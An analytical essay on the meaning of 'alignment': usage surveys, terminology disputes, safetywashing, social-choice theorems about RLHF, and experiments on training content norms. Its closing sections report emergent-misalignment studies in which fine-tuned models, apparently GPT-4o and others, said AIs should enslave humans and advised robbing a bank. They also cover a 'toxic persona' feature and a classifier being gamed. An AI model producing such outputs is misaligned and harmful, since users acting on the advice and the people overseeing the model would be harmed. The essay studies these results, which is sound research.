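*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) gives the most detailed count of current usage. It uses "sociotechnical alignment" to mean making an AI system's behaviour socially desirable, which includes content norms and much else.

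Dönmez and Falenska took papers from 2022 to August 2025 from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language and computing. Of 37,260 abstracts, 1,089 contained at least two words from a list that included "alignment", "moral" and "preferences". They used software to group these by topic and discarded groups that were clearly about something else, such as medicine, which left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts and judged that 497 were about alignment. Of these, Dönmez and Falenska kept the 281 that had a social focus and dealt with text.

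They sorted these papers in two ways. The annotators labelled each abstract with the behaviour that its authors wanted from a model, and could give it several labels. Dönmez and Falenska merged similar labels, so sexism, offensiveness, hate and toxicity all became "toxicity". The most common label of all was "underspecified", meaning that the abstract didn't clearly state what behaviour the authors wanted. Separately, software grouped the abstracts by their vocabulary, and put each in one group:

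| What the papers treat as alignment | Papers | Share of 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and optimising for people's preferences | 75 | 27% |
| Fit with values, morals and cultures | 66 | 23% |
| Bias and fairness | 45 | 16% |
| Safety constraints | 32 | 11% |
| Personalisation | 25 | 9% |
| Transfer between languages | 21 | 7% |
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 17 | 6% |

Safety looks more prominent in the annotators' labels than it does here. In these papers, "safety" often means refusing harmful requests, sometimes including biased ones, so even the 11% doesn't measure research on AI takeover.

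Dönmez and Falenska conclude that researchers do comparatively little work on fitting models to the values and morals of whole populations. That sounds a little too strong given the 66 papers in the second row, of which 28 are on values, 22 on morals and 16 on culture. But some of these papers study the values a model seems to have, without comparing it with any population. The papers on culture, about 6% of the total, most directly fit the kind of work Dönmez and Falenska describe.

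Dönmez and Falenska deliberately selected papers with a social focus, so their study can't show what share of all alignment research concerns content norms. Their intermediate count is more useful, because 57% of the 497 papers that annotators judged to be about alignment had a social focus and dealt with text. This suggests that such work is an ordinary part of alignment in this research community, though people who study AI takeover often publish elsewhere. The study is good evidence that the word is broad now, but its sample begins in 2022, so it can't show whether the word used to be narrower.

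### Disagreement and confusion

The usual evidence that people are confused is much weaker. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, the post that proposed the words "aimability" and "goalcraft", reports that its author's Twitter polls found people "relatively evenly split" between defining alignment as making AI do what somebody intends and defining it as making AI good. The post doesn't give the number of votes or the wording of the questions, or describe the respondents. Even an exact 50–50 split would tell you only about the people who saw the polls and chose to vote.

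A word causes confusion only if it leads someone to a wrong conclusion, so a split vote on its meaning also doesn't show that people are confused. Americans and Britons, for example, disagree about what "football" means, but mostly they know that they disagree.

One reader of Christiano's 2022 post complained that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics" and asked whether anyone still cared about extinction. Christiano answered that most people working on alignment care more about long-term risks, and that even in ChatGPT's training, honesty and helpfulness each mattered more than political correctness. Another reader took the post's title to mean that alignment had nothing to do with present-day problems, when Christiano was only distinguishing the research from particular uses of it. These are anecdotes, but they show people misunderstanding something, which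 the polls do not.

Grietzer and Jha think that the trouble goes beyond content norms. In *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, they list six things that somebody or other calls "the alignment problem":

1. preventing AI agents from taking over;
2. making AI reasoning intelligible to people;
3. making AI good at solving problems as specified;
4. making AI strengthen human agency instead of eroding it;
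5. getting advanced AI agents to learn what humans value;
6. ensuring that AI leads to good outcomes for society in the long term.

On Grietzer and Jha's six-item list, a rule about ethnic jokes could belong under "solving problems as specified" if the developer's concern is obedience, or under long-term outcomes if the concern is prejudice. If all six items were already called "alignment", companies that added content norms didn't spoil a clear term. The list dates from 2024, so it can't establish how old the confusion is. Christiano's recollections are better evidence of that.

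Their list does explain how a vague word can do harm. Suppose one researcher thinks making models more obedient on everyday tasks will help prevent a takeover, and another thinks it is irrelevant. Both can say they work on alignment and never discover they disagree. One commenter under the essay replied that broad labels are useful, and that nobody minds "ethics" covering both organ donation and the nature of moral truth. That seems right for the name of a field, but a broad label can mislead when someone announces progress on "the" alignment problem, because listeners will assume it is the problem they care about.

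*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* warns that the word "alignment" can falsely reassure people. When developers call a model aligned, they mean that it seems aligned to them, but others may think someone has proved it. People may also hear that alignment is going well and conclude that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even though an AI that obeys its developer perfectly could still help that developer stage a coup.

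*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* describes a possible case of harm outside research. The European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives. According to the paper, Parliament chose them because Anthropic claimed that its Constitutional AI method was value-aligned, although nobody had evaluated the method independently. If so, a public body treated "value-aligned" as a kind of certificate. This is a single case, and the paper's source for it is one of its own authors. Still, the harm is more concrete than most that people attribute to the word. A different term for rules about offence might not have prevented it, since officials would presumably find "safe" or "constitutional" just as reassuring.

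### Anger at cautious models

When Christiano wrote that people annoyed by timid chatbots might turn against alignment research, a commenter replied that this was already happening, citing the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0. Its maker, Stability AI, had delayed the release to retrain it on pictures without sexual content. The commenter suspected that the company had set its filter badly and thrown out many ordinary pictures of people, which would explain why the new version seemed worse at drawing them. Users were angry, and many decided they would have to train their own models. The commenter knew of someone who had bought a machine with four expensive A100 processors for this reason, and had heard rumours of a second purchase.

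One machine and a rumour are weak evidence of a backlash. The incident suggests that restrictions can push people towards models that nobody else controls, which could matter for safety. But the commenter doesn't report that anyone blamed "alignment" or became less worried about AI takeover. The buyers planned to retrain a model to do what they wanted, so if anything they were looking for a way to align models with themselves.

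Other replies questioned whether there would be a backlash if customers had a choice. One commenter argued that people would have little to complain about if they could find an AI that suited them. Christiano disagreed, arguing that someone who finds most houses ugly is still annoyed after finding a nice one, because they had to search for it and still have to visit friends who live in ugly ones. He added that people get angry about politics that doesn't affect their own lives.

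The same commenter raised a harder problem. If only a few companies build powerful AI, they could all teach it the same ideology, and techniques for making AI obedient would help them do it. Someone could understand the word correctly and still oppose alignment research for this reason. Christiano replied that such a person should oppose AI development itself rather than hope that nobody can control AI. That may be good advice, but changing the vocabulary would still not end all the hostility.

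Evidence from the past two years doesn't settle whether the wider use of "alignment" has done harm. The US government's 2025 order against "woke AI" shows that content norms can anger powerful people, but objecting to what models say is different from objecting to research on controlling them. A fairly cheap experiment could test the question directly. Researchers could show people some irritating AI refusals, describe them to half the group as "alignment" and to the other half as "company policy", and then ask everyone whether they support research on keeping advanced AI under control. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

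Casper thinks that neglecting present-day problems causes a bigger backlash. He bases this on a number of conversations with sympathetic people outside the field who felt that its members had dismissed them. This evidence is no stronger than the story about Stable Diffusion. A commenter under his post drew the opposite conclusion, that anyone who wants to influence the engineers who build AI should keep their distance from people who work on bias, because those engineers tend to regard such people as "annoying scolds".

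They are talking about different audiences, so both could be right. Fairness researchers may resent being told that their subject doesn't matter, and engineers may resent being scolded. Casper's point also isn't really an argument for using one word, because a safety researcher could call content norms something other than alignment and still treat the people who work on them with respect.

### Easier work under the same name

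The most serious charge is that the broad meaning of "alignment" draws effort away from the hardest problem. Critics accuse developers of "safetywashing", which means claiming progress on safety for work that makes a model more capable or easier to sell. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how green they are.

*OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* raised the suspicion that OpenAI was "alignment-washing", or stretching the word "alignment" to cover things it was already good at. A commenter objected that a vague plan was equally consistent with a company still working out the details. The author agreed that the suspicion was very speculative and said that much of it rested on a personal judgement of OpenAI's chief executive.

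InstructGPT shows why these accusations are hard to settle. According to the critique, a model that fails to follow simple instructions lacks capability, not alignment. Christiano distinguished between teaching a model to understand instructions, which he would also call capability, and training it to follow instructions it already understands, which he would call alignment. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. When the researchers put examples in GPT-3's prompt to show it what to do, the figure fell to 71%. GPT-3 could evidently do some of the work but didn't do it without the examples, so the improvement, which was also very useful for selling the product, was at least partly alignment in Christiano's sense.

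*Safetywashing* (2024) tested the general charge by comparing dozens of chat models' scores on safety tests with their general capabilities and the amount of computing used to train them. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with capability. A correlation of 0.9, for example, would mean that capability accounts for about 81% of the variation in a test's scores (0.9² = 0.81), and a company could expect to climb the safety ranking simply by training a more capable model.

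This is good evidence that companies can report progress on safety without doing much specifically for safety, but not that content norms are to blame. A more capable model isn't necessarily more polite, so a test for demeaning jokes might correlate with capability less than a test for accuracy does, though a low correlation wouldn't make it a good test, as the paper points out. The study also measured scores, not how researchers spend their time. To show that content norms had displaced work on takeover, you would need to know how the same people or money would otherwise have been used.

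Critics disagree about which work is too easy. The author who complained about OpenAI thought that work on toxicity was distracting people from the risk of extinction. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* argues that researchers flock to aimability because they can quickly improve a number and publish a paper, and that they neglect goalcraft, which includes choosing content norms.

### Other words

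"Alignment" was itself once proposed as a replacement for "AI safety". *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"* favors the newer term because "AI safety" had come to include ethical and security concerns of every kind. People had tried to fix the older term by separating short-term from long-term safety. According to *Alignment and Safety, part one*, this grouped fairness with preventing self-driving car crashes and implied that the risk of extinction was far away.

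The meaning of "alignment" then began to slip too. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be "safe"*, a researcher who preferred the word to "safety" remarked on this and said it might need replacing. Others wanted to return to "safety". *Branding* argues for "AGI safety", where AGI means AI with broad, roughly human-like abilities, because politicians and engineers already understand safety but don't know what alignment is. *Don't call it AI alignment* recommends "AI safety" for the field and "AI control" for the technical problem, which is close to the name that Christiano gave up in 2017. One commenter there asked whether an AI that killed thousands of people a year, but never conquered humanity, would count as safe.

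Some people have tried coining new terms. In 2023 OpenAI started a team on "superalignment", meaning the control of AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team the following year, but researchers still use the word. "AI notkilleveryoneism" is deliberately clumsy, so that no company is likely to borrow it for a product. A commenter under Grietzer and Jha's essay objected that journalists who came across the term would stop taking the subject seriously. A reader of the post on "goalcraft" predicted that serious people would never use that word, because it sounded like something from a fantasy novel. Dönmez and Falenska were still using "alignment" in 2026.

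Adding a qualifier has worked better. "Intent alignment" and "value alignment" are still in use years after researchers introduced them, perhaps because they don't require anyone else to stop using the word. Christiano usually avoids the problem by spelling out the goal, which is to work out how to build an AI that won't deliberately kill us. He keeps "alignment" for one of the technical problems involved.

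## What formal results say about separating values from method

People who treat content norms as pure policy assume that someone can decide what a chatbot should do about ethnic jokes, and engineers can then train it to do that with methods that would work equally well for any other decision. They would be wrong if training methods suited some targets better than others, or if using those methods required engineers to settle questions the decision left open.

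### Six possible targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses the term "simple thesis" for the assumption that researchers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets them "load" whatever values they like later. Some people who accept it also conclude that the philosophical questions can wait.

"What people want" covers several different targets. Suppose a user asks for a joke about an ethnic group to tell at an office party. On Gabriel's list, the chatbot could follow:

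1. the user's instructions, and write the joke;
2. the user's intentions, and write a different joke if the aim is only to make colleagues laugh;
3. the preferences that the user's behaviour reveals, and write a cruel joke if the user has always picked cruel ones;
4. the preferences the user would have if rational and well informed, for instance about the new manager's background;
5. the user's interests, and advise against telling such jokes at work;
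6. moral values, as an individual or a society defines them, so that the colleagues count too.

Gabriel prefers principles that combine several of these, partly because preferences can be a poor guide. Some people want to hurt others, and people who have had few opportunities may learn to expect little. Members of a group that is used to insults might therefore rate a demeaning joke as normal, and a model trained on their ratings would learn to treat it as acceptable.

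### When the method limits the goal

Gabriel doubts the simple thesis mainly because reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a total score. This suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism, better than it suits rights, which rule out certain acts however much good they would do.

"Never demean a protected group" has the form of a right. A developer who turns it into a penalty within a single score changes it, because a funny enough joke can then outweigh the penalty. A very large penalty would prevent that, but would probably also cause more over-refusal, because the reward model can only estimate which jokes are demeaning. Other methods maximise a score within fixed limits, but Gabriel notes that developers must spell out those limits in full beforehand. He presents all this as a likely difficulty, not as proof that rights can't be built in.

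Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, add that alignment targets differ in how easy the relevant data are to collect and how reliable they are. A developer can easily ask people which of two jokes they prefer, but finding out which one serves their long-term interests is much harder.

In *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, Grietzer and Jha call the assumption that values can be separated from method "content indifference". They argue that a goal may be easy to express under one training method and very unnatural under another. Their essay has no worked example of this, but the picture of a doctor is one. They accept that someone might discover a fully general method, perhaps by reading goals from people's brains, but see no reason to count on it.

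### Three mixes of doctors

Imagine a country with four ethnic groups, where some groups are more likely than others to enter medicine. A developer wants an image generator to represent people inclusively when users there ask for "a doctor". With invented figures, three reasonable targets for every 100 pictures would be:

| Group | Equal shares | Share of the country's doctors | Share of its population |
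|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| C | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| D | 25 | 5 | 5 |

Equal shares make every group visible but misrepresent the country's population. Workforce shares describe the profession accurately but reproduce the effects of whatever has kept group C out of medicine. Population shares treat groups in proportion to their size but misdescribe the profession. The three targets agree only if all the groups are the same size and equally likely to become doctors; otherwise, averaging the targets would satisfy none of them.

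The developer also needs different information for each kind of share. Equal shares require only a list of groups, though people may dispute the list. Workforce shares require employment statistics, and population shares require knowing which country the user is in.

The training method makes a further difference. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on combining people's preferences, give the ideal outcome of training against a reward model. In the notation used earlier for OpenAI's method, it is

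π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The final probability of an output is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose an image generator trained this way originally draws men 80% of the time and women 20%, and the developer wants 50% each. Pictures of women then need to score β × ln 4 higher than pictures of men, which is about 0.028 points with OpenAI's β of 0.02. If the gap were 0.1 points, the share of women would rise to about 97%, and with no gap it would stay at 20%.

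Scores that help find the best answer are therefore a clumsy way to set proportions. A developer could meet any of the three targets much more easily by adding words to users' prompts at the desired rates. Grietzer and Jha are right about this case, since the same goal is awkward to reach with one method and simple with another.

The word lists used for debiasing involve similar choices, such as how to treat "receptionist" and "queen". Großmann adds that whether a system is judged biased depends on which attributes count as protected, which words count as neutral and which measure the researcher uses. Großmann concludes from this and other evidence that alignment isn't well defined.

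Großmann considers two replies. Gabriel and Keeling argue that developers can align AI with principles that come from a fair process, without finding the correct values. Großmann answers that developers would then have to define a fair process. Dai and Xiao argue that developers can manage conflicting objectives together without resolving the conflict. Großmann agrees that this can produce useful systems but says that managing the conflict still takes continual value judgements.

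Both answers seem correct, but they don't show that alignment lacks a definition. There are three candidate targets, and a company that has announced one of them, equal shares, can count its pictures to find out whether it succeeded.

### A vote on a joke

The doctor example assumes that one developer picks the target. Developers who train on human ratings often want the model to reflect what many people prefer, so they need a way to combine conflicting preferences.

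Suppose 100 raters consider three responses to a request for an ethnic joke: telling it, reworking it into something gentler, and refusing. Fifty-five raters prefer them in that order. The other 45 rank reworking first, refusing second, and telling last.

If the developer holds a majority vote on each pair, telling wins, because it beats each rival by 55 to 45. Another method, the Borda count, gives a response two points for each rater who ranks it first, one point for second place and none for last. Reworking then wins easily:

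| Response | Pairwise votes won | Borda points | Average chance of beating a rival | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling | 2 | 110 | 55% | 0.99 |
| Reworking | 1 | 145 | 72.5% | 1.52 |
| Refusing | 0 | 45 | 22.5% | 0 |

The last column comes from fitting the formula that OpenAI used for its reward model to these votes, with refusing set at zero. It ranks the responses in the same order as the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning always does this under certain conditions. The developer therefore gets the Borda order without having chosen it, and may never have heard of the Borda count.

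The proof is short. Training adjusts each response's score until no small change would improve the fit. At that point, for every response y,

average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of P(y beats z)

The right-hand side is the Borda count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

The reward model matches these averages by making errors on individual contests that offset each other. In the example, it predicts that telling beats reworking 37% of the time and beats refusing 73% of the time, when the true figure for both is 55%. The next stage of training can then turn a small difference in scores into a near certainty. With a β of 0.02, the ideal outcome of that stage multiplies the odds of reworking over telling by more than a hundred billion.

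*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with favourite colours, in which red wins although three people out of five prefer blue, and calls the result counterintuitive. In the joke example, though, reworking may still be the right answer, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 raters rank telling last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses, and that critics accuse it of rewarding blandness. When people argue over content norms, they disagree about whether a chatbot should please a narrow majority or avoid upsetting a large minority.

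### How the details change the winner

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs of responses picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, and small departures from them can change the result.

Developers usually get the responses that raters compare by sampling from a model, which may rarely refuse. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda count so that it depends on how often each response is sampled. Under their formula, reworking the joke wins only if refusals make up more than 10% of the sampled responses, and telling it wins below that. An engineer could therefore change the winner from reworking to telling by sampling from a less cautious model, even though the raters' opinions stay the same.

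Near-duplicate responses cause similar trouble. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, warn that they badly affect the Borda count, and chatbots produce them constantly. Ten polite versions of the same refusal could count as ten separate responses for reworking to beat. One remedy in Halpern and colleagues' survey gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but somebody has to define how similar two responses must be for this to apply.

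Recording the votes differently can also change the winner. Many developers collect several ratings of each pair and keep only the majority's verdict, treating dissenting ratings as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks responses by how many pairwise votes they win, so telling comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that standard training also respects majorities, assuming a single person rates each pair. The Borda result therefore applies to one important way of training, but not to every possible dataset.

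Raters who understand the system can exploit it. If 36 of the 55 who like the joke falsely put reworking last, reworking's total falls to 109 points and telling the joke wins with 110. This incentive to lie, which Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, probably matters little for contractors who are paid by the hour, but it could matter a lot if a company invited the public to vote on its norms.

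### No rule without a drawback

The choice of voting rule can change which option wins, even when the votes stay the same. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, A, B and C. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which builds a ranking from pairwise majorities and drops the narrowest when they conflict, puts B first.

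Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some drawback is unavoidable. With three or more options, suppose a rule must:

- produce a consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings;
- put A above B whenever everyone does;
- decide between A and B using only how people rank those two.

The only rules that do all three are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda count breaks the last requirement. In the joke example, if the only options are telling the joke and reworking it, telling wins by 55 to 45. Adding refusal, which every rater thinks is worse than reworking, makes reworking win. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual lesson is to relax this requirement, which allows many reasonable rules but doesn't identify a best one.

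*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) analyzes training on human feedback using Arrow's theorem and a theorem about individual rights by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen showed that a rule that works for any set of preferences and follows unanimous ones can guarantee control over a personal matter to at most one person. A company therefore couldn't promise everyone a veto over jokes about themselves and also promise never to override a unanimous preference.

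Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Most people might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if each person's preferences are consistent. A reward model can't represent this, because its scores always form a single ranking. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) as showing that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows.

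That result applies to general preferences, but opinions about offence may follow a simpler pattern. If raters differ only in how strict they are, and each prefers responses closer to their own ideal, majority preferences can't form a cycle.

A method called Nash learning avoids the single ranking by working directly from the comparisons. It trains a model whose responses are preferred at least half the time when compared with those of any other model. When there is a cycle, the model varies its response. When one response beats all the others, as telling does here, the ideal version gives that response every time.

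### What comparisons leave out

A vote for one joke over another doesn't record how much the rater cares. The 55 might find the original slightly funnier while the 45 find it deeply humiliating. Or the 55 might love it while the 45 are only mildly uncomfortable. The votes are the same in both cases, but reworking the joke produces more total satisfaction in the first, and telling the original probably does in the second.

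Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always identify the response with the highest average value from comparisons alone. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This helps most users a little and badly hurts the few who need the money. A demeaning joke could easily have the same pattern of small benefits and large harms. But the researchers also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

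Suppose one response is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Their averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Halpern and colleagues report that a developer with only one comparison per rater can't determine which response to prefer on such grounds, even in fairly simple models, but that two comparisons per rater are enough under some further assumptions.

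This is the clearest formal support for Grietzer and Jha's criticism. If an engineer decides to ask each rater only one question, perhaps to save money, a policy team can't later apply an egalitarian norm, because the necessary data won't exist.

Developers who have only ordinary comparisons can still limit the loss in average satisfaction. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) evaluates a method by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average the method achieves. Let η measure how reliably people choose the response they like more. For large η, the ratio for Nash learning is about η/2, which is the best guarantee any method can offer with this information. For the standard method, it is at least about η and may be as high as the order of η². This is a good reason to use Nash learning to protect average satisfaction, but it is less persuasive to someone who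 thinks that avoiding humiliation matters more than the average.

### When even unanimous raters lose

The Borda count at least respects unanimous preferences, so if everyone prefers reworking to refusing, reworking gets the higher score. This guarantee can fail when a reward model has to score responses that nobody has rated, as every practical reward model does.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that score each response with a weighted sum over a fixed list of features. They proved that the usual ways of fitting the weights can produce a model that scores one response higher even when every rater prefers the other. The model's scores can also contradict majority preferences that are consistent with one another.

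Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example that needs only one rater. To restate it with jokes, suppose the features are funniness and kindness, and the rater cares mostly about kindness. Joke A is much funnier than joke B and equally kind. Joke C is slightly kinder and slightly less funny than B. The rater ranks them A, C, B.

If the size of the weights is limited, training puts nearly all the weight on funniness, because that is what separates A from B and C. The model then ranks B above C, although the only person it learned from cares mostly about kindness and would rank C above B. With several raters, no explicit limit is necessary, because their disagreements can restrict the weights in much the same way.

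Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles as voters, which makes the problem relevant to methods like Constitutional AI. A response could be more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower score. They prove that this can still happen with more flexible scoring formulas, including some small neural networks.

The proofs construct cases in which the method fails, but they don't show how common such cases are in practice. The simplest version of the theory also doesn't cover training the features as well as the weights, which developers often do. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that differences between elections and training on feedback may affect how the classic theorems apply.

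Better engineering can reduce the problem. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies two requirements: it follows unanimous preferences and consistent majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that, in an idealised setting, choosing suitable comparisons ensures that unanimous preferences are followed again, without changing the training method. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than the standard model.

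### What is left of the handover

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that current training pipelines are "not value-neutral", since each one amounts to a rule for making collective decisions. This is right about pipelines meant to reflect many people's preferences. But a company can also decide alone, and Arrow's theorem permits such a dictator. If the company writes its own norm and uses raters only to spot violations, it has no preferences to combine. When two raters disagree about whether a joke breaks the norm, at least one of them has made a mistake.

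Ge and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They accept that the standard statistical method fits cases where people make imperfect guesses about a common truth, but they think a different approach may suit legitimate differences of opinion. The theorems therefore count strongly against treating "train it on what people prefer" as a complete instruction, and much less against "train it to follow our rulebook". OpenAI's early training had elements of both, because contractors followed written guidance but used their own judgement in cases it didn't cover.

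The handover can also work with more detailed instructions. A policy team could ask engineers to follow the majority, or to avoid anything that a sizeable minority finds insulting, and researchers are developing methods for both. None of the theorems establishes whether a company, its users or a legislature should give those instructions. Conitzer and colleagues, who want developers to use social choice theory, leave the legal and political questions to further research. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that alignment is a matter of governance "rather than engineering alone", but presents this as a complement to technical work.

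An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows why both are needed. They used comparisons from Anthropic, half rated for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Their alternative learns a range of possible scores for each answer, which reflects disagreement in the ratings. When they judged answers by the bottom of this range, that rate fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts fell only from 68% to 66%.

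To do this, they had to choose how near the bottom to look, and they chose the lowest 1%. If the same setting were applied to jokes, a few strongly offended raters would outweigh almost everyone else. At 50%, they would have little influence. An engineer can change this number quickly, but a company that wants to control its content norms should probably have an opinion about it.

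## What experiments show about training models on content norms

If getting a chatbot to avoid demeaning people is the same technical problem as getting it to follow any other goal, the same training methods should work for both and fail in similar ways. Training on one might also interfere with the other. Researchers can test these predictions without agreeing on which norms a chatbot should have.

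### One method, several norms

Peng and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2020. They penalised GPT-2, a small language model, for breaking social norms, and the same method also worked with classifiers for toxic language and negative sentiment. The procedure doesn't depend on what the classifier detects, so it would work just as well if *Goofus & Gallant* taught bad manners.

The share of sentences that paid workers judged to break social norms fell from 58% to 23% in everyday stories, from 73% to 53% in plot outlines, and from 27% to 18% in science fiction.

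The experiment had two problems that weren't specific to manners. The classifier trained on the comic did poorly on everyday stories, so the researchers had to collect new labels. And in the science fiction, the number of sentences the classifier judged bad fell by 55%, while the number the workers judged bad fell by only 31%. GPT-2 may have learned to write some sentences that the classifier wrongly passed, which would be a small case of the specification problem. But the gap appeared in only one of the three kinds of story, so it could have another cause.

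### From insecure code to hateful answers

More surprisingly, some experiments found that training a model on one kind of behaviour changed others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The user hadn't asked for the holes and wasn't told about them.

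They then asked the model about other subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that it advised a bored user to try taking expired medications and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. It also said that AIs should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported rates as high as 50%.

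Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on a dataset in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, points out that the answers in this last dataset were identical to the harmful ones and only the requests differed. So insecure code caused the problem only when the examples looked like an assistant quietly harming someone who trusted it.

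Fine-tuning on subjects other than code can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on correct ones. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

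Wang and colleagues produced the same effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning. The model received only a score for each answer, and developers instil many content norms the same way. A developer who rewards the wrong thing in one area could therefore change how a model talks about people in another.

It is less clear how much these experiments show about offence. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Of their 44 test prompts, ten concerned health and ten asked for opinions. They had no category for jokes or for the treatment of social groups, so their scores don't measure how often a misaligned model would demean someone.

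Betley and colleagues also did not train a model on demeaning jokes to see whether it would start writing insecure code. In their closest experiment, they trained GPT-4o to continue lists with numbers that have bad associations, such as 666 and the neo-Nazi code 1488. This also produced misaligned answers, but mainly when the questions had a format similar to the training examples.

### A toxic character

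Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o to find out why bad advice about cars should lead to bank robbery. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of simpler patterns, called features. Their search had three steps:

1. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 whose activity had risen on the test prompts.
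2. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it became misaligned.
3. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, and read the texts that activated them.

The strongest feature was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they examined.

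Experiments suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Some of these characters are more likely than others to give wrong advice, so training a model on wrong advice strengthens them, and the model also picks up their other habits. Some o3-mini models trained this way even mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

The feature that most affects whether GPT-4o recommends crimes is also active on abusive language. This is the best evidence so far that norms about speech and norms about other conduct depend on some of the same mechanisms inside a model. But the behaviours don't all change together. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature led to more illegal recommendations without more factual errors, while strengthening a feature related to sarcasm did increase factual errors.

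Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public parameters. By strengthening individual features, they got aligned models to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They traced the features to web documents on themes such as villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as requests and answers did. Apparently, exposure to such content matters less than training a model to answer in that way.

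### Whether training created the hatred or uncovered it

Giordani has a different explanation. Companies train models not to be hateful and not to harm users, often at the same stage. If fine-tuning on insecure code erodes that training, both kinds of bad behaviour could return together, without the model learning anything new about being evil.

Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions, and that version after fine-tuning on insecure code. One test measured the probability each version assigned to an answer in which the model wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The probability was very low for the instruction-trained version. It was much higher for the base model and the insecure-code version, and very similar between those two.

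If Giordani is right, hateful output and insecure code may appear together only because companies chose to suppress both in the same training. In that case, their appearing together wouldn't show that content norms belong with other alignment problems.

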